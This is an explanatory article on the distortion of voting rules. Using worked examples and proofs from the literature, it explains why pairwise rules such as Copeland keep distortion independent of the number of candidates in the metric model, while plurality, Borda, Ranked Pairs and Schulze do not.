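# Why voting rules based on pairwise comparisons can have distortion independent of the number of candidates

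## Voters, ballots and the measure called distortion

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, such as whom to elect or where to build a hospital. It centers on voting rules, which are procedures that take ballots and return a winner. Most ballots record only the order in which a voter ranks the candidates. A voter who ranks A above B may be nearly indifferent or may dread B, and the ballot is the same in both cases. Distortion measures how much a group can lose because ballots omit the strength of preferences. It is the largest factor by which a rule's winner can be worse than the best candidate, across all the preferences that could have produced those ballots.

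Some voting rules that use only pairwise comparisons between candidates keep distortion below a fixed number, however many candidates run. Under rules that count first choices, distortion often grows with the number of candidates. This difference depends on what one assumes about voters, and under some assumptions it reverses.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced the measure in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*. They had in mind software agents, which usually assign each candidate an exact utility and then take part in an election that uses only their orderings. For human voters, the case for orderings is mostly that they take less effort. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, that people find it much easier to compare options than to put a number on each.

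### The definition

Each of n voters ranks m candidates, and the n rankings together form a preference profile. Each voter's ranking is based on numbers, one for each candidate, that the voting rule does not receive. The sum of all voters' numbers for a candidate is the candidate's total welfare if the numbers are utilities, or total cost if they are costs.

A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total welfare to the winner's. It is the highest value this ratio can reach or approach over all profiles and all utilities that would have led the voters to submit the rankings in those profiles. With costs instead of utilities, the ratio is the winner's total cost divided by the lowest total cost. A rule with distortion 1 always picks a best candidate. If the distortion is 4, the winner has at least a quarter of the best possible welfare, or at most four times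 the lowest possible cost. For a rule that picks its winner at random, the ratio uses the expected welfare or cost.

The survey opens with an example in which half the voters prefer a to b, the other half prefer b to a, and the rule elects a. Suppose a's supporters hardly care who wins and have utility 1/2 for both candidates, while b's supporters have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. Then a's total welfare is n/4 and b's is 3n/4, three times as much. Electing b would not avoid the problem, because the ballots would be the same if b's supporters had utility 1/2 for both candidates and a's supporters had utility 1 for a and 0 for b.

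Low distortion is a demanding standard because the rule's single choice must be nearly optimal for every possibility at once, as *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) notes for hidden distances. A distortion guarantee needs no assumption about which preferences are common, but a rule that does well in ordinary elections can still have very high distortion because of a single contrived profile.

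### Two models of voters

In the utility model, each voter has a nonnegative utility for each candidate, and nothing connects one voter's utilities to another's. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, observes that rescaling each voter's utilities separately doesn't change any ranking, so rankings alone cannot put different voters on a common scale. Researchers therefore assume a scale. The classic assumption is unit-sum, where each voter's utilities add up to 1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume only that each utility lies between 0 and 1.

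In the metric model, voters and candidates are points in a space, and a voter's cost for a candidate is the distance between them. The space may be a political spectrum, or a map on which the candidates are possible sites for a public building and the costs are travel distances. The voting rule does not receive these distances as input, but they satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from x to z is never longer than going through y. This condition puts all voters' costs on the same scale and limits how far they can diverge, but some loss is still unavoidable. For example, suppose candidates a and b each have half the voters' support, with a's supporters halfway between the two candidates and b's supporters exactly at b. The total cost of electing a is then three times that of electing b, and the expected cost of choosing by coin toss is twice that of electing b.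 Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* to show that no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below 3 and no randomized rule can guarantee distortion below 2.

In both models, voters rank candidates exactly by utility or distance. Later variants add noise, so a voter with a weak preference sometimes reports the opposite one.

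### What one can ask a voter

The easiest question for a voter is which candidate is their favourite, but the answer doesn't show how they rank the other m − 1. A full ranking does, but with ten candidates the voter must choose one of 3,628,800 possible orders. A pairwise question asks which of two candidates is better. Ten candidates form only 45 pairs, and no voter has to judge them all, since asking a random sample of voters about each pair gives a good estimate of how all the voters would split. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025) mention this as one advantage of pairwise questions in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*. Such questions are also a common way to collect human feedback for training language models.

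The win rate of a against b is the fraction of voters who prefer a to b, so the win rates in the two directions sum to 1. A weighted tournament is the full table of win rates. An unweighted tournament records only which candidate wins the majority vote in each pair, so a win by 51 to 49 counts the same as a win by 99 to 1. A pairwise rule is a voting rule whose result depends only on the weighted or unweighted tournament. A top-choice rule uses only each voter's favourite.

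Take 100 voters and three candidates:

- 40 voters rank A, B, C
- 35 voters rank C, B, A
- 25 voters rank B, C, A

Here is the weighted tournament, with each entry giving the percentage of voters who prefer the row candidate to the column candidate.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | – | 65 |
| C | 60 | 35 | – |

A has the most first choices but loses to both rivals, because the 60 voters who do not rank it first all rank it last. B beats both rivals despite having the fewest first choices.

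### Six voting rules

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first choices. In the example that is A, with 40 votes against 35 for C and 25 for B.

Random dictator, a top-choice rule like plurality, picks one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. A therefore wins with probability 40%, C with 35% and B with 25%.

Copeland elects the candidate who wins the most pairwise majority votes, with ties broken by a fixed order. The size of each win does not affect the result. B has two wins, C has one and A has none, so Copeland elects B. Charikar, Tan and colleagues trace the idea to Ramon Llull in the 13th century.

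Borda elects the candidate with the highest average win rate. When voters rank every candidate, this is the same as giving a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower, a method Nicholas of Cusa proposed in the 15th century. B averages 62.5%, C 47.5% and A 40%, so B wins again.

Maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s, draws the winner from a probability distribution that no other distribution beats on expected pairwise margin. When one candidate beats every other, as B does here, that candidate wins with probability 1.

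*Plurality Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2022) introduced the newest of the six rules, plurality veto. Each candidate starts with their first-choice votes. Voters then take turns removing one vote from the remaining candidate they like least, until only one vote is left, and the candidate who holds it wins. In the example, B wins whatever the order of turns, because 60 voters like A least, enough to remove A's 40 votes, and 40 like C least, enough to remove C's 35.

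Copeland, Borda and maximal lotteries are pairwise rules, but plurality veto is not, because it uses voters' first choices and then their last choices.

### What a lottery does with a cycle

Pairwise majorities can form a cycle, in which no candidate beats all the others, even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose that of 100 voters, 30 rank A > B > C, 40 rank B > C > A, 15 rank C > A > B, and 15 rank A > C > B. Then A beats B with 60% of the vote, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 55%.

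Each candidate wins one pairwise comparison, so Copeland uses its tie-break. Borda elects B, whose average win rate is 55%, compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C, but 60% of the voters prefer A to B. Electing A or C would also leave a majority preferring another candidate, since 55% prefer C to A and 70% prefer B to C.

The maximal lottery elects A with probability 4/7, B with 1/7 and C with 2/7. In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B beats C by 40 points, C beats A by 10, and A beats B by 20, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2. One can check the lottery by comparing each candidate with a random draw from it, counting a candidate drawn against itself as 50%.

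- A against the lottery: 4/7 × 50 + 1/7 × 60 + 2/7 × 45 = 350/7 = 50%
- B against the lottery: 4/7 × 40 + 1/7 × 50 + 2/7 × 70 = 350/7 = 50%
- C against the lottery: 4/7 × 55 + 1/7 × 30 + 2/7 × 50 = 350/7 = 50%

No candidate gets above 50%, so no mixture of candidates does either. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe this as a game in which two players each choose a distribution over candidates, and a random voter compares one draw from each. The maximal lottery is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee holds before the draw, but if the lottery then picks A, for example, a majority still prefers C to A.

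The cycle also shows that a weighted tournament leaves out information about the ballots. If we replace the four groups with 30 voters who rank the candidates A, B, C, 30 who rank them C, A, B, 25 who rank them B, C, A, and 15 who rank them B, A, C, all three win rates stay the same, so every pairwise rule has to treat the two electorates alike. But the first choices change, so plurality elects A in the first electorate, by 45 to 40 to 15, and B in the second, by 40 to 30 to 30. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) also stresses that pairwise rules discard information. It is not obvious that such rules should outperform any others.

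### The safer winner depends on the model

Go back to the first 100 voters, where plurality elects A while Copeland and Borda elect B. Which choice risks more?

In the metric model, B and C could share a point one unit away from A. If A's 40 supporters stand halfway between the two points and the other 60 voters stand with B and C, the voters' total distance is 40 × ½ + 60 = 80 to A and 20 to B, a factor of 4. These positions fit the ballots because a voter equally far from two candidates may rank either one first. If the 40 instead stand with A and the 60 stand halfway, the total distance is 30 to A and 70 to B, a factor of 7/3. A bound from Charikar, Tan and colleagues implies that no other arrangement that fits the ballots gives either winner a larger factor, so B is clearly the safer choice.

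With unit-sum utilities the order flips, and plurality's winner, A, has lower distortion than B on the same ballots. B does worst when its 25 supporters give each candidate utility 1/3 and everyone else gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the rest. B's total welfare is then about 8.3 against 48.3 for A, a factor of 5.8. A does worst when its 40 supporters give each candidate 1/3, C's 35 supporters give everything to C, and B's 25 split their utility evenly between B and C. A's total is then 13.3 against 60.8 for C, a factor of about 4.6.

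These numbers are small with three candidates, but the gaps between rules widen as m grows. In the metric model, *Approximating optimal social choice under metric preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) finds that plurality and Borda both have distortion 2m − 1, while Copeland has distortion 5 for any m. All three rules therefore have distortion 5 with three candidates, but with ten, plurality and Borda reach 19. For unit-sum utilities, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reports that plurality's distortion grows in proportion to m², the best possible growth rate for a deterministic rule, while Borda and Copeland have no bound that depends on m alone. The paper also proves that when voters' rankings are noisy in a particular way, Borda and Copeland both have bounds that do not depend on m. Borda's distortion can thus be unbounded, linear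 in m, or bounded independently of m, so whether distortion stays bounded as m grows depends on the assumptions about voters as well as the rule.

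## Pairwise rules fail when ballots hide strength of preference (2006 to 2012)

Procaccia and Rosenschein found in 2006 that no deterministic voting rule has bounded distortion if utilities can take any nonnegative values. One voter might care more than all the others together. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues point out in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2012) that the unit-sum assumption prevents this by giving all voters equal weight.

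Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that Borda's distortion is unbounded even with this common scale. The same is true of Copeland and of any rule that always elects a candidate who beats every rival by a majority when such a candidate exists. One example election is enough to prove all three results.

### A second choice that everyone shares

There are four candidates, A, B, C and W. A third of the voters put A first, a third put B first and a third put C first. Every voter ranks W second.

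W beats A with two thirds of the vote, because only A's own supporters prefer A to W. W beats B and C by the same margin, so Copeland elects W with three wins out of three. Borda also elects W, because W's average win rate is 66.7% and no rival's can exceed 55.6%, however the voters order their last two candidates. Maximal lotteries elects W with probability 1.

Suppose each voter has utility 1 for their favourite and 0 for everyone else. A, B and C each have a total welfare of n/3, and W has none. The gap is still large if W's welfare is positive. If each voter has utility 0.999 for their favourite and 0.001 for W, then A's total is 0.333n and W's is 0.001n, so A's is 333 times as large. This factor grows without limit as the utility for W approaches zero.

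The same ballots also fit voters who divide their utility equally between their favourite and W. W then has a total utility of n/2 and each rival has n/6, so W is the best choice by a factor of 3.

Pairwise rules fail in the first electorate because an exact comparison counts the same toward the win rate whether the voter's preference is strong or negligible. With utilities of 0.999 and 0.001, W still wins 2 to 1, even though the two thirds who prefer W to A do so by only 0.001 each, while A's supporters prefer A to W by 0.998.

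### Other pairwise rules have the same problem

No deterministic pairwise rule can avoid such a result, however it uses the win rates. Let half the voters rank the candidates in some order and the other half in exactly the reverse order. Every win rate is then 50%, whichever order we started from, so the rule must elect the same candidate, X, every time. With at least three candidates, we can pick an order that puts X neither first nor last. If all voters give their whole unit of utility to their favourite, X has zero welfare and the two favourites have n/2 each.

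Choosing the winner by lottery can lower the distortion, but it still grows linearly with m. Drawing a candidate uniformly at random, without looking at any ballots, gives an expected welfare of n/m. No candidate's welfare exceeds n, so the distortion is at most m. A randomized pairwise rule cannot improve on that by more than a factor of about 2. When every win rate is 50%, some candidate wins with probability at most 1/m. Suppose half the voters rank that candidate first and give it utility 1, while the other half rank it last but give every candidate utility 1/m. The candidate's welfare is then slightly over n/2, while the lottery's expected welfare is at most n/m, so the distortion is at least (m + 1)/2.

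Pairwise data alone therefore cannot make distortion independent of m. That also requires an assumption connecting how often voters prefer a candidate with how much they gain if that candidate wins.

### What a first choice guarantees

Plurality does have a bound under the unit-sum assumption. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, derive it in a few steps:

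- The n first-choice votes go to m candidates, so the plurality winner has at least n/m of them.
- Each of these voters has utility at least 1/m for the winner, because the largest of m numbers that add up to 1 cannot be below 1/m.
- The winner's total welfare is therefore at least n/m × 1/m = n/m².
- No candidate's welfare can exceed n, so the ratio is at most m².

Only a first-place ranking guarantees that a candidate gives the voter any utility. A second choice may be worth anything from 0 to 1/2, so W's two-thirds majorities guarantee little utility. On the four-candidate ballots, the bound on plurality's distortion is 16, but the actual worst case is at most about 6.3.

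Caragiannis and Procaccia also asked whether voters could get distortion below order m² by choosing their plurality votes differently. They had in mind cooperative software agents, such as rovers on Mars that must agree on one of a million joint plans. Each rover would need about 20 million bits to report a utility for every plan on a scale of one to a million, but only 20 bits to cast a plurality vote. The designer can program any method for turning utilities into a vote, so a rover need not vote for its favourite plan. They prove that every deterministic method still has distortion of order m². Anshelevich and colleagues credit Caragiannis and coauthors with proving in 2017 that the same limit applies to all deterministic rules, including those that use full rankings.

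Their survey sketches a proof, illustrated here with ten candidates. Eight are each ranked first by an eighth of the voters. The other two are X, whom half the voters rank second, and Y, whom the other half rank second. Voters with the same first choice also share a second choice. A deterministic rule must elect either one of the eight or one of X and Y, and either choice can lead to high distortion.

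If the rule elects X, the voters who rank X second may care only about their favourites, while those who rank Y second divide their utility equally between their favourite and Y. X then has zero welfare and Y has n/4. If the rule elects Y, the same can happen with the roles swapped.

If the rule elects one of the eight favourites, say one whose supporters rank X second, those supporters may be indifferent and give every candidate 1/10. The winner's welfare is then n/8 × 1/10 = n/80. Y can again have at least n/4, which is 20 times as much. So no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 20 with ten candidates. For larger even m, the same construction gives a lower bound of m(m − 2)/4.

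### How much a lottery helps

Boutilier and colleagues then studied randomized rules and found that the best possible distortion is close to the square root of m. To see why it cannot be much lower, take 100 candidates and divide the voters into ten equal groups, each with its own favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten favourites a probability of at most 1/10. Suppose that candidate's supporters have utility 1 for it, and all other voters are indifferent, with utility 1/100 for each candidate. That candidate then has a total welfare of 0.109n, and every other candidate has 0.009n. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 0.019n, so the best candidate's welfare is at least 5.7 times as high. In general, the factor is at least √m/3.

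For the other direction, the paper gives a simple rule based on harmonic scores. A candidate gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. A voter's kth choice cannot have utility above 1/k, because the k − 1 candidates ranked above it have at least as much utility and the voter's utilities sum to 1. A candidate's score is therefore at least its welfare. The rule tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a candidate uniformly at random or with probability proportional to its score.

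Each half of the rule covers a different case. If the best candidate has a high score, the proportional draw picks it often enough. A low score means that the best candidate's welfare is also low, so the uniform draw's expected welfare of n/m isn't too far behind. The distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)), or about 47 with 100 candidates, where no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2,450. A more intricate rule in the same paper comes within a factor of order log* m of the square-root limit. (log* m is the number of times one has to take a logarithm to bring m down to 1, and it grows so slowly that it stays at or below 5 for any realistic m.)

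The harmonic rule uses each candidate's positions in the rankings, which win rates do not determine. This lets it get below the (m + 1)/2 limit for pairwise rules when m is large.

### Do these results recommend plurality?

Taken at face value, the results imply that plurality is better than Copeland and Borda, and many social choice theorists would count that against the theory. Plurality suffers from the spoiler effect, in which a losing candidate changes who wins by drawing votes from a similar one. In the first election of the previous section, A won under plurality. If B had not run, B's supporters would have voted for C, who would have beaten A by 60 to 40. Alipour and Goyal call plurality's advantage counterintuitive and think such findings have limited the framework's influence on the design of real voting systems.

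The main defence of the worst-case guarantee, which they also mention, is that it assumes no particular distribution of utilities. People choosing a voting rule usually don't know how strongly future voters will care, and the guarantee can't fail because they guessed wrong. It still depends on the unit-sum scale and on voters ranking candidates exactly by utility.

Plurality's advantage is also modest, even though its bound is optimal. With ten candidates, the m² bound guarantees only 1% of the best possible welfare, and no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 5%. Other rules can achieve a bound of order m² too. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) introduces pruned plurality veto, which removes every candidate whose first-choice votes fall below a fixed fraction of n/m and then runs plurality veto on the rest. Every remaining candidate has enough first-choice votes for the argument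 about plurality to apply, with a different constant. Unlike plurality, the rule has constant distortion in the metric model.

Another reply is that the worst case is the wrong test. Boutilier and colleagues themselves call their worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. In their second model, each voter's utilities are drawn at random from a known distribution. If the draws are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a voter's kth choice among m candidates has an expected utility of (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). Expected utility falls by the same amount with each step down the ranking, just as Borda points do, so Borda has the highest expected welfare of any voting rule.

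On the four-candidate ballots, this assumption gives W an expected total of 0.6n and each rival at most about 0.53n. Borda's choice of W is therefore correct on average, although its worst-case distortion on the same ballots is unbounded. That worst case arises only if nearly every voter is almost indifferent between their second choice and their last.

Uniform, independent utilities are not very realistic either, as the paper notes, because they make every ranking equally likely. Its third model therefore uses a rule learned from samples of voters' utilities. In tests on simulated voters and one real dataset, Borda lost very little welfare on average. This is some evidence that elections like the one with W are rare, but one real dataset is not enough to show how rare.

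### Adding structure to the model

Researchers who wanted better worst-case guarantees had to assume more about voters or change what voters report. Procaccia and Rosenschein had taken the first approach in 2006, by assuming that each voter's utility falls in equal steps down the ranking. Plurality's distortion is then m − 1, and Borda always picks a best candidate because its points are the utilities. But this assumption, which Caragiannis and Procaccia describe as very strong, removes the original problem, since a ranking now reveals exactly how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another.

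Their own paper took the second approach and made the votes random. Each agent votes for a candidate with probability equal to its utility for that candidate, so a candidate's expected number of votes equals its total welfare. In the four-candidate election, W would get about half the votes if voters divided their utility equally between W and their favourite, and about one vote in a thousand if each voter's utility for W were 0.001. Plurality's distortion under this method approaches 1 when voters far outnumber candidates. Software agents can follow such instructions, but people asked for their favourite will usually name it. Later work on noisy voting found that human errors can carry some of the same information.

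For exact rankings, the most influential extra assumption was that costs are distances in a metric space. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) points out that no rule can guarantee a constant factor without some restriction on utilities, and describes the metric model as a special case that allows one. Under this model, a voter's ranking also limits how far each candidate can be from other voters, and Copeland's distortion falls from unbounded to 5.

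## Why two pairwise majorities are enough when votes follow distance (2015)

*Approximating optimal social choice under metric preferences* defines the cost of candidate X to voter v as the distance between them, d(v, X). The metric space can have any number of dimensions, and the distance may stand for the number of issues on which the two disagree.

The triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, limits how strongly voters can feel about the candidates they rank, but it does not rule out any set of ballots. For any rankings, each voter's distances to the candidates can be set between 1 and 2, in the order of that voter's ranking. A detour from a voter to a candidate goes through at least one other candidate and one other voter, so it has at least three legs and a length of at least 3, which is longer than any direct route. Majority cycles can therefore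 occur in the metric model, as they can in the utility model.

### What the triangle inequality rules out

Switching from utilities to costs would not by itself bound distortion. Suppose 51 of 100 voters have cost 0 for both W and B, while the other 49 have cost 0 for B and 1 for W. If the 51 indifferent voters all rank W first, W wins the majority vote with a total cost of 49, against 0 for B.

No distances can produce these costs. If a voter is at distance 0 from both W and B, the two candidates are at the same point, so no other voter can be close to B and far from W.

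The same reasoning works when the distances are not zero. Let D be the distance between W and B. The route from W to B through a voter v is at least as long as D, so d(v, W) + d(v, B) ≥ D. If v prefers W to B, then d(v, B) ≥ d(v, W), so d(v, B) ≥ D/2. When W is far from B, even a voter who only slightly prefers W therefore cannot be very close to B.

The triangle inequality also limits how much B's supporters can lose. For any voter v, d(v, W) ≤ d(v, B) + D, so electing W instead of B increases that voter's distance from the winner by at most D.

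An almost indifferent majority can still outvote a minority with much more at stake. But each majority voter would have a cost of at least D/2 if B won, and electing W instead raises each minority voter's cost by at most D. The minority's total loss therefore can't be many times larger than B's total cost.

### What one pairwise win guarantees

Suppose a fraction α of the voters prefers W to B. The two limits above then give a bound on W's cost:

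- Each of the αn voters who prefer W is at least D/2 from B, so B's cost is at least αnD/2.
- Electing W instead of B costs these voters nothing extra, and it costs each of the other (1 − α)n voters at most D extra. W's cost is therefore at most B's cost plus (1 − α)nD.
- The first step implies that nD is at most 2/α times B's cost. W's cost is then at most 1 + 2(1 − α)/α times B's, which simplifies to 2/α − 1.

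No smaller factor would be correct, because if the αn voters are halfway between W and B and everyone else is at B, W's total distance to the voters is exactly 2/α − 1 times B's.

With α = 1/2 the factor is 3, and with α = 2/3 it is 2. In the 100-voter example at the start, 40% of voters preferred A to B, and the formula gives the factor of 4 found there. The four-candidate election that made pairwise rules perform badly in the utility model does not do so here. W beat each rival with two thirds of the vote, so W's total distance from the voters is at most twice that of any rival.

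A candidate who beats every rival by a majority therefore has a total distance to the voters at most three times that of the best candidate, however many candidates there are. The harder elections are those where the majorities form a cycle and no such candidate exists.

### Why no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3

Two candidates are enough to show that 3 is the limit. In the earlier even split between candidates a and b, the voters' total distance to a is three times their total distance to b if a's supporters stand halfway between the two and b's supporters stand at b.

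Electing b instead gives no better guarantee, because the same ballots also fit the mirror image of these positions, where b's total distance to the voters is three times a's. Full rankings add no information, because a ranking of two candidates is a single comparison.

The example also works without an exact tie. In *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences*, Skowron and Elkind place n + 1 voters just on the first candidate's side of the midpoint and n voters exactly at the second candidate. The first candidate wins by one vote, but its total distance from the voters is almost three times the second candidate's.

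Majority vote is thus the best possible deterministic rule for two candidates. The differences between rules appear when there are more.

### How identical candidates defeat plurality

As in the utility model, plurality's guarantee follows from the winner having at least n/m first-choice votes. These voters prefer the winner to every rival, so α is at least 1/m against each rival, and the inequality gives a factor of at most 2m − 1.

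Plurality can perform this badly, as Skowron and Elkind show with candidates and voters on a line. Nine of ten candidates share one point, and the tenth, W, stands 2 units away. Of the 100 voters, 90 stand at the shared point and split their votes among the nine candidates there, ten votes each. The other ten voters stand halfway between that point and W, and vote for W.

All ten candidates now have ten votes, so a tie-break may elect W. One more voter at the halfway point would make W the sole winner. W's total distance from the 100 voters is 10 × 1 + 90 × 2 = 190. The total for each of the other nine candidates is 10, so W's is 19 times as large.

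With 100 candidates, the factor is 199. Ninety-nine candidates share a point with 99 voters, each of whom votes for a different one of them. One more voter stands halfway between that point and W, and votes for W. W's total distance from the voters is 1 + 99 × 2 = 199, while every other candidate's is 1.

The 99 candidates are equally good for every voter, so adding more of them only divides the voters' first choices into smaller shares. It doesn't split pairwise majorities. In the ten-candidate election, each of the other nine candidates beats W by 90 to 10, so Copeland elects one of them.

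### From a Copeland winner to any rival in two wins

A Copeland winner W may lose to the best candidate B, but W then always beats some third candidate Y who beats B.

To see why, suppose there were no such Y. Then B would beat every candidate that W beats. B also beats W, so B would have at least one more win than W. If W had six wins, for example, B would have at least seven. That contradicts W having the most wins. (The argument assumes that every pairwise vote has a winner, so a rule has to break exact ties between two candidates in some way.)

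The uncovered set contains every candidate who, for each rival, either beats that rival directly or beats someone who does. A Copeland winner always belongs to it.

Copeland's distortion does not grow with the number of candidates because a chain of at most two pairwise wins connects the Copeland winner to the best candidate. This holds even in an election with a thousand candidates and majority cycles with hundreds of members. If each win limits how much worse the winner can be than the loser, two wins also limit how much worse the Copeland winner can be than the best candidate.

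### Why the factor is 5 and not 9

Applying the inequality twice shows that W's total distance to the voters is at most 9 times B's, because W's is at most 3 times Y's and Y's is at most 3 times B's. This bound is independent of m, but it is too pessimistic, because the two worst cases need the same voters in different places. For W's total to be three times Y's, half the voters must be at Y. For Y's total to be three times B's, half must be at B and the other half halfway between B and Y, which leaves nobody at Y.

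Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl lower the bound to 5 by treating separately the cases where Y is and is not closer to B than W is. Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, gives a more general proof, which amounts to pairing up voters when the chain has two majorities.

The pairing uses a longer detour. A voter u can reach W by going first to B, then to another voter v, and then to W:

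d(u, W) ≤ d(u, B) + d(v, B) + d(v, W)

Assume n is even. (If it is odd, count every voter twice.) Let P be a group of n/2 voters who prefer W to Y, and let Q be a group of n/2 voters who prefer Y to B. Some voters may be in both groups and some in neither. Because P and Q are the same size, the number of voters only in P equals the number only in Q.

We first replace distances to W with distances to Y. A voter v in P is at least as close to W as to Y, so d(v, W) ≤ d(v, Y). Pair each voter u outside P with a different voter v in P. By the detour, d(u, W) is at most d(u, B) + d(v, B) + d(v, Y). Adding up over all voters gives

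cost of W ≤ cost of B + 2 × (total distance from P to Y).

Next we replace distances to Y with distances to B. If a voter v in P is also in Q, then d(v, Y) ≤ d(v, B). Pair each voter v who is in P only with a different voter u who is in Q only. The same kind of detour, now ending at Y, gives d(v, Y) ≤ d(v, B) + d(u, B) + d(u, Y). Since u prefers Y to B, the right-hand side is at most d(v, B) + 2d(u, B). Therefore

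total distance from P to Y ≤ total distance from P to B + 2 × (total distance from voters in Q only to B).

Substituting this into the first result leaves only distances to B. The table shows how many times each voter's distance to B appears in the final bound.

| Voter's group | Prefers W to Y | Prefers Y to B | Times counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | yes | yes | 3 |
| P only | yes | not required | 3 |
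| Q only | not required | yes | 5 |
| Neither | not required | not required | 1 |

No distance counts more than five times, so W's cost is at most 5 times B's.

The table also shows that the factor can approach 5 only if nearly all of B's cost comes from voters who are in Q only. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (Munagala and Wang, 2019) gives an example in which W, B and Y are on a line at −2, 0 and 2. Fifty voters are at B and rank the candidates B, W, Y. Another fifty are at 1, halfway between B and Y, and rank the candidates Y, B, W. W's cost is 50 × 2 + 50 × 3 = 250, and B's is 50.

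In this election W ties with Y, and Y ties with B. Since the space need not be an ordinary plane, we can add one voter who is 2 units from all three candidates and ranks them W, Y, B. W then beats Y by 51 to 50, Y beats B by 51 to 50, and B beats W by 100 to 1. Each candidate has one win, so Copeland's tie-break may elect W. In a larger electorate with the same proportions, the extra voter hardly changes the total distances, and the factor approaches 5.

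This result is strange because almost everyone prefers B to W. Copeland ignores the size of each win, and the three candidates have the same number of wins. Every deterministic rule that uses only the unweighted tournament has the same problem, because whichever candidate it elects from the cycle could be in W's position. Later rules that also use the size of each win have distortion below 5.

Kempe's proof also covers longer chains. If k pairwise majorities connect W to B, W's total distance from the voters is at most 2k + 1 times B's. Three wins give a factor of 7 instead of 3³ = 27, and each further win adds only 2. A chain through all m candidates has m − 1 wins, which gives 2m − 1, the same as plurality's bound. To keep this bound from growing with m, a rule must guarantee a chain that stays short however many candidates there are.

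Copeland's distortion is also 5 if we judge candidates by the distance to the median voter instead of the total distance, and Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl prove that no deterministic rule can do better. Plurality and Borda have unbounded distortion under this measure when there are three or more candidates. In the election with nine identical candidates, the median voter is at distance 0 from the best candidate and 2 from W.

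### Pairwise data can still give a bad winner

Borda is a pairwise rule, but its distortion in the metric model is 2m − 1, the same as plurality's. The inequality depends on how many voters prefer the winner to the best candidate. Borda elects the candidate with the highest average support against all rivals, and that candidate can still lose heavily to the best one.

Reversing the positions in the plurality example puts B alone at one point and nine rivals together at another, 2 units away. Ninety voters are at B. The other ten are halfway between the two points and rank all nine rivals ahead of B. All 100 voters rank the rivals in the same order, with W first.

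B beats every rival with 90% of the vote, so B's average share is 90%. W gets only 10% against B but 100% against each of the other eight rivals, so W's average is (8 × 100 + 10)/9, which is also 90%. One more voter at the halfway point would give W the higher average. Even without that voter, a tie-break may elect W, whose total distance from the voters is 190, compared with 10 for B. W's eight unanimous wins are against candidates who are exactly as far from every voter as W is.

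Borda's distortion is also at most 2m − 1. A voter who prefers B to W gives B at least one more point than W, and a voter who prefers W gives W at most m − 1 more points than B. For W to match B's total, at least 1/m of the voters must prefer W to B, and the inequality then gives the same bound.

Skowron and Elkind prove that no scoring rule, meaning a rule that gives a candidate a fixed number of points for each position in a voter's ranking, has distortion independent of m. Their general lower bound, 1 + 2√(ln m − 1), grows slowly, passing 5 only at about 150 candidates, but the scoring rules they analyse individually do much worse. For example, electing the candidate with the highest harmonic score has distortion of at least order m/ln m, even though a lottery based on these scores did well in the utility model.

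The bad examples for scoring rules rely on unusual placements of candidates. Kempe mentions earlier work showing that many scoring rules have constant expected distortion if the candidates are a random sample of the voters. With such a sample, it would be very unlikely to have nine candidates at one point and 90% of the voters at another.

### Long chains in Ranked Pairs and Schulze

Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method both use win rates and elect a candidate who beats every rival, if there is one. They differ from Copeland in how they handle cycles.

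Ranked Pairs goes through the pairwise results from the most lopsided to the closest, keeping each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. It elects the candidate with no losses among the kept results. The Schulze method compares chains of pairwise results, where a chain's strength is the lowest win rate in it. It elects a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

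Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl thought Ranked Pairs might have distortion 3 and proved this for elections in which no majority cycle has more than four candidates. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) disproved the general conjecture with an example where the distortion is 5. Kempe then showed that the distortion of both rules grows in proportion to √m. For large m, it lies between about 0.7√m and 2.8√m.

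The upper bound follows from a property of both rules. If a fraction p of voters prefers the best candidate B to the winner W, there is a chain of candidates from W to B in which at least a fraction p of voters prefers each candidate to the next. But the chain may pass through a large share of the candidates.

With 5,000 candidates, if at least 1% of voters prefer W to B, the inequality for a single comparison gives a factor of at most 199. If fewer than 1% do, then fewer than 1% of voters disagree with each step in the chain. Over any 50 consecutive steps, more than half of voters therefore agree with every step, so they prefer the first candidate to the last, and we can replace the 50 steps with one majority. A chain of up to 5,000 steps shrinks to at most 100 majorities, which gives a factor of at most 201.

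Kempe also constructs elections where the loss reaches this order of magnitude. For 5,000 candidates, the lower bound is about 50, ten times Copeland's worst case. The Schulze method takes the strength of wins into account, but it can still elect someone many steps away from the best candidate. This matters in practice because, as Kempe notes, the method is widely used by organizations.

### Do voters' preferences behave like distances?

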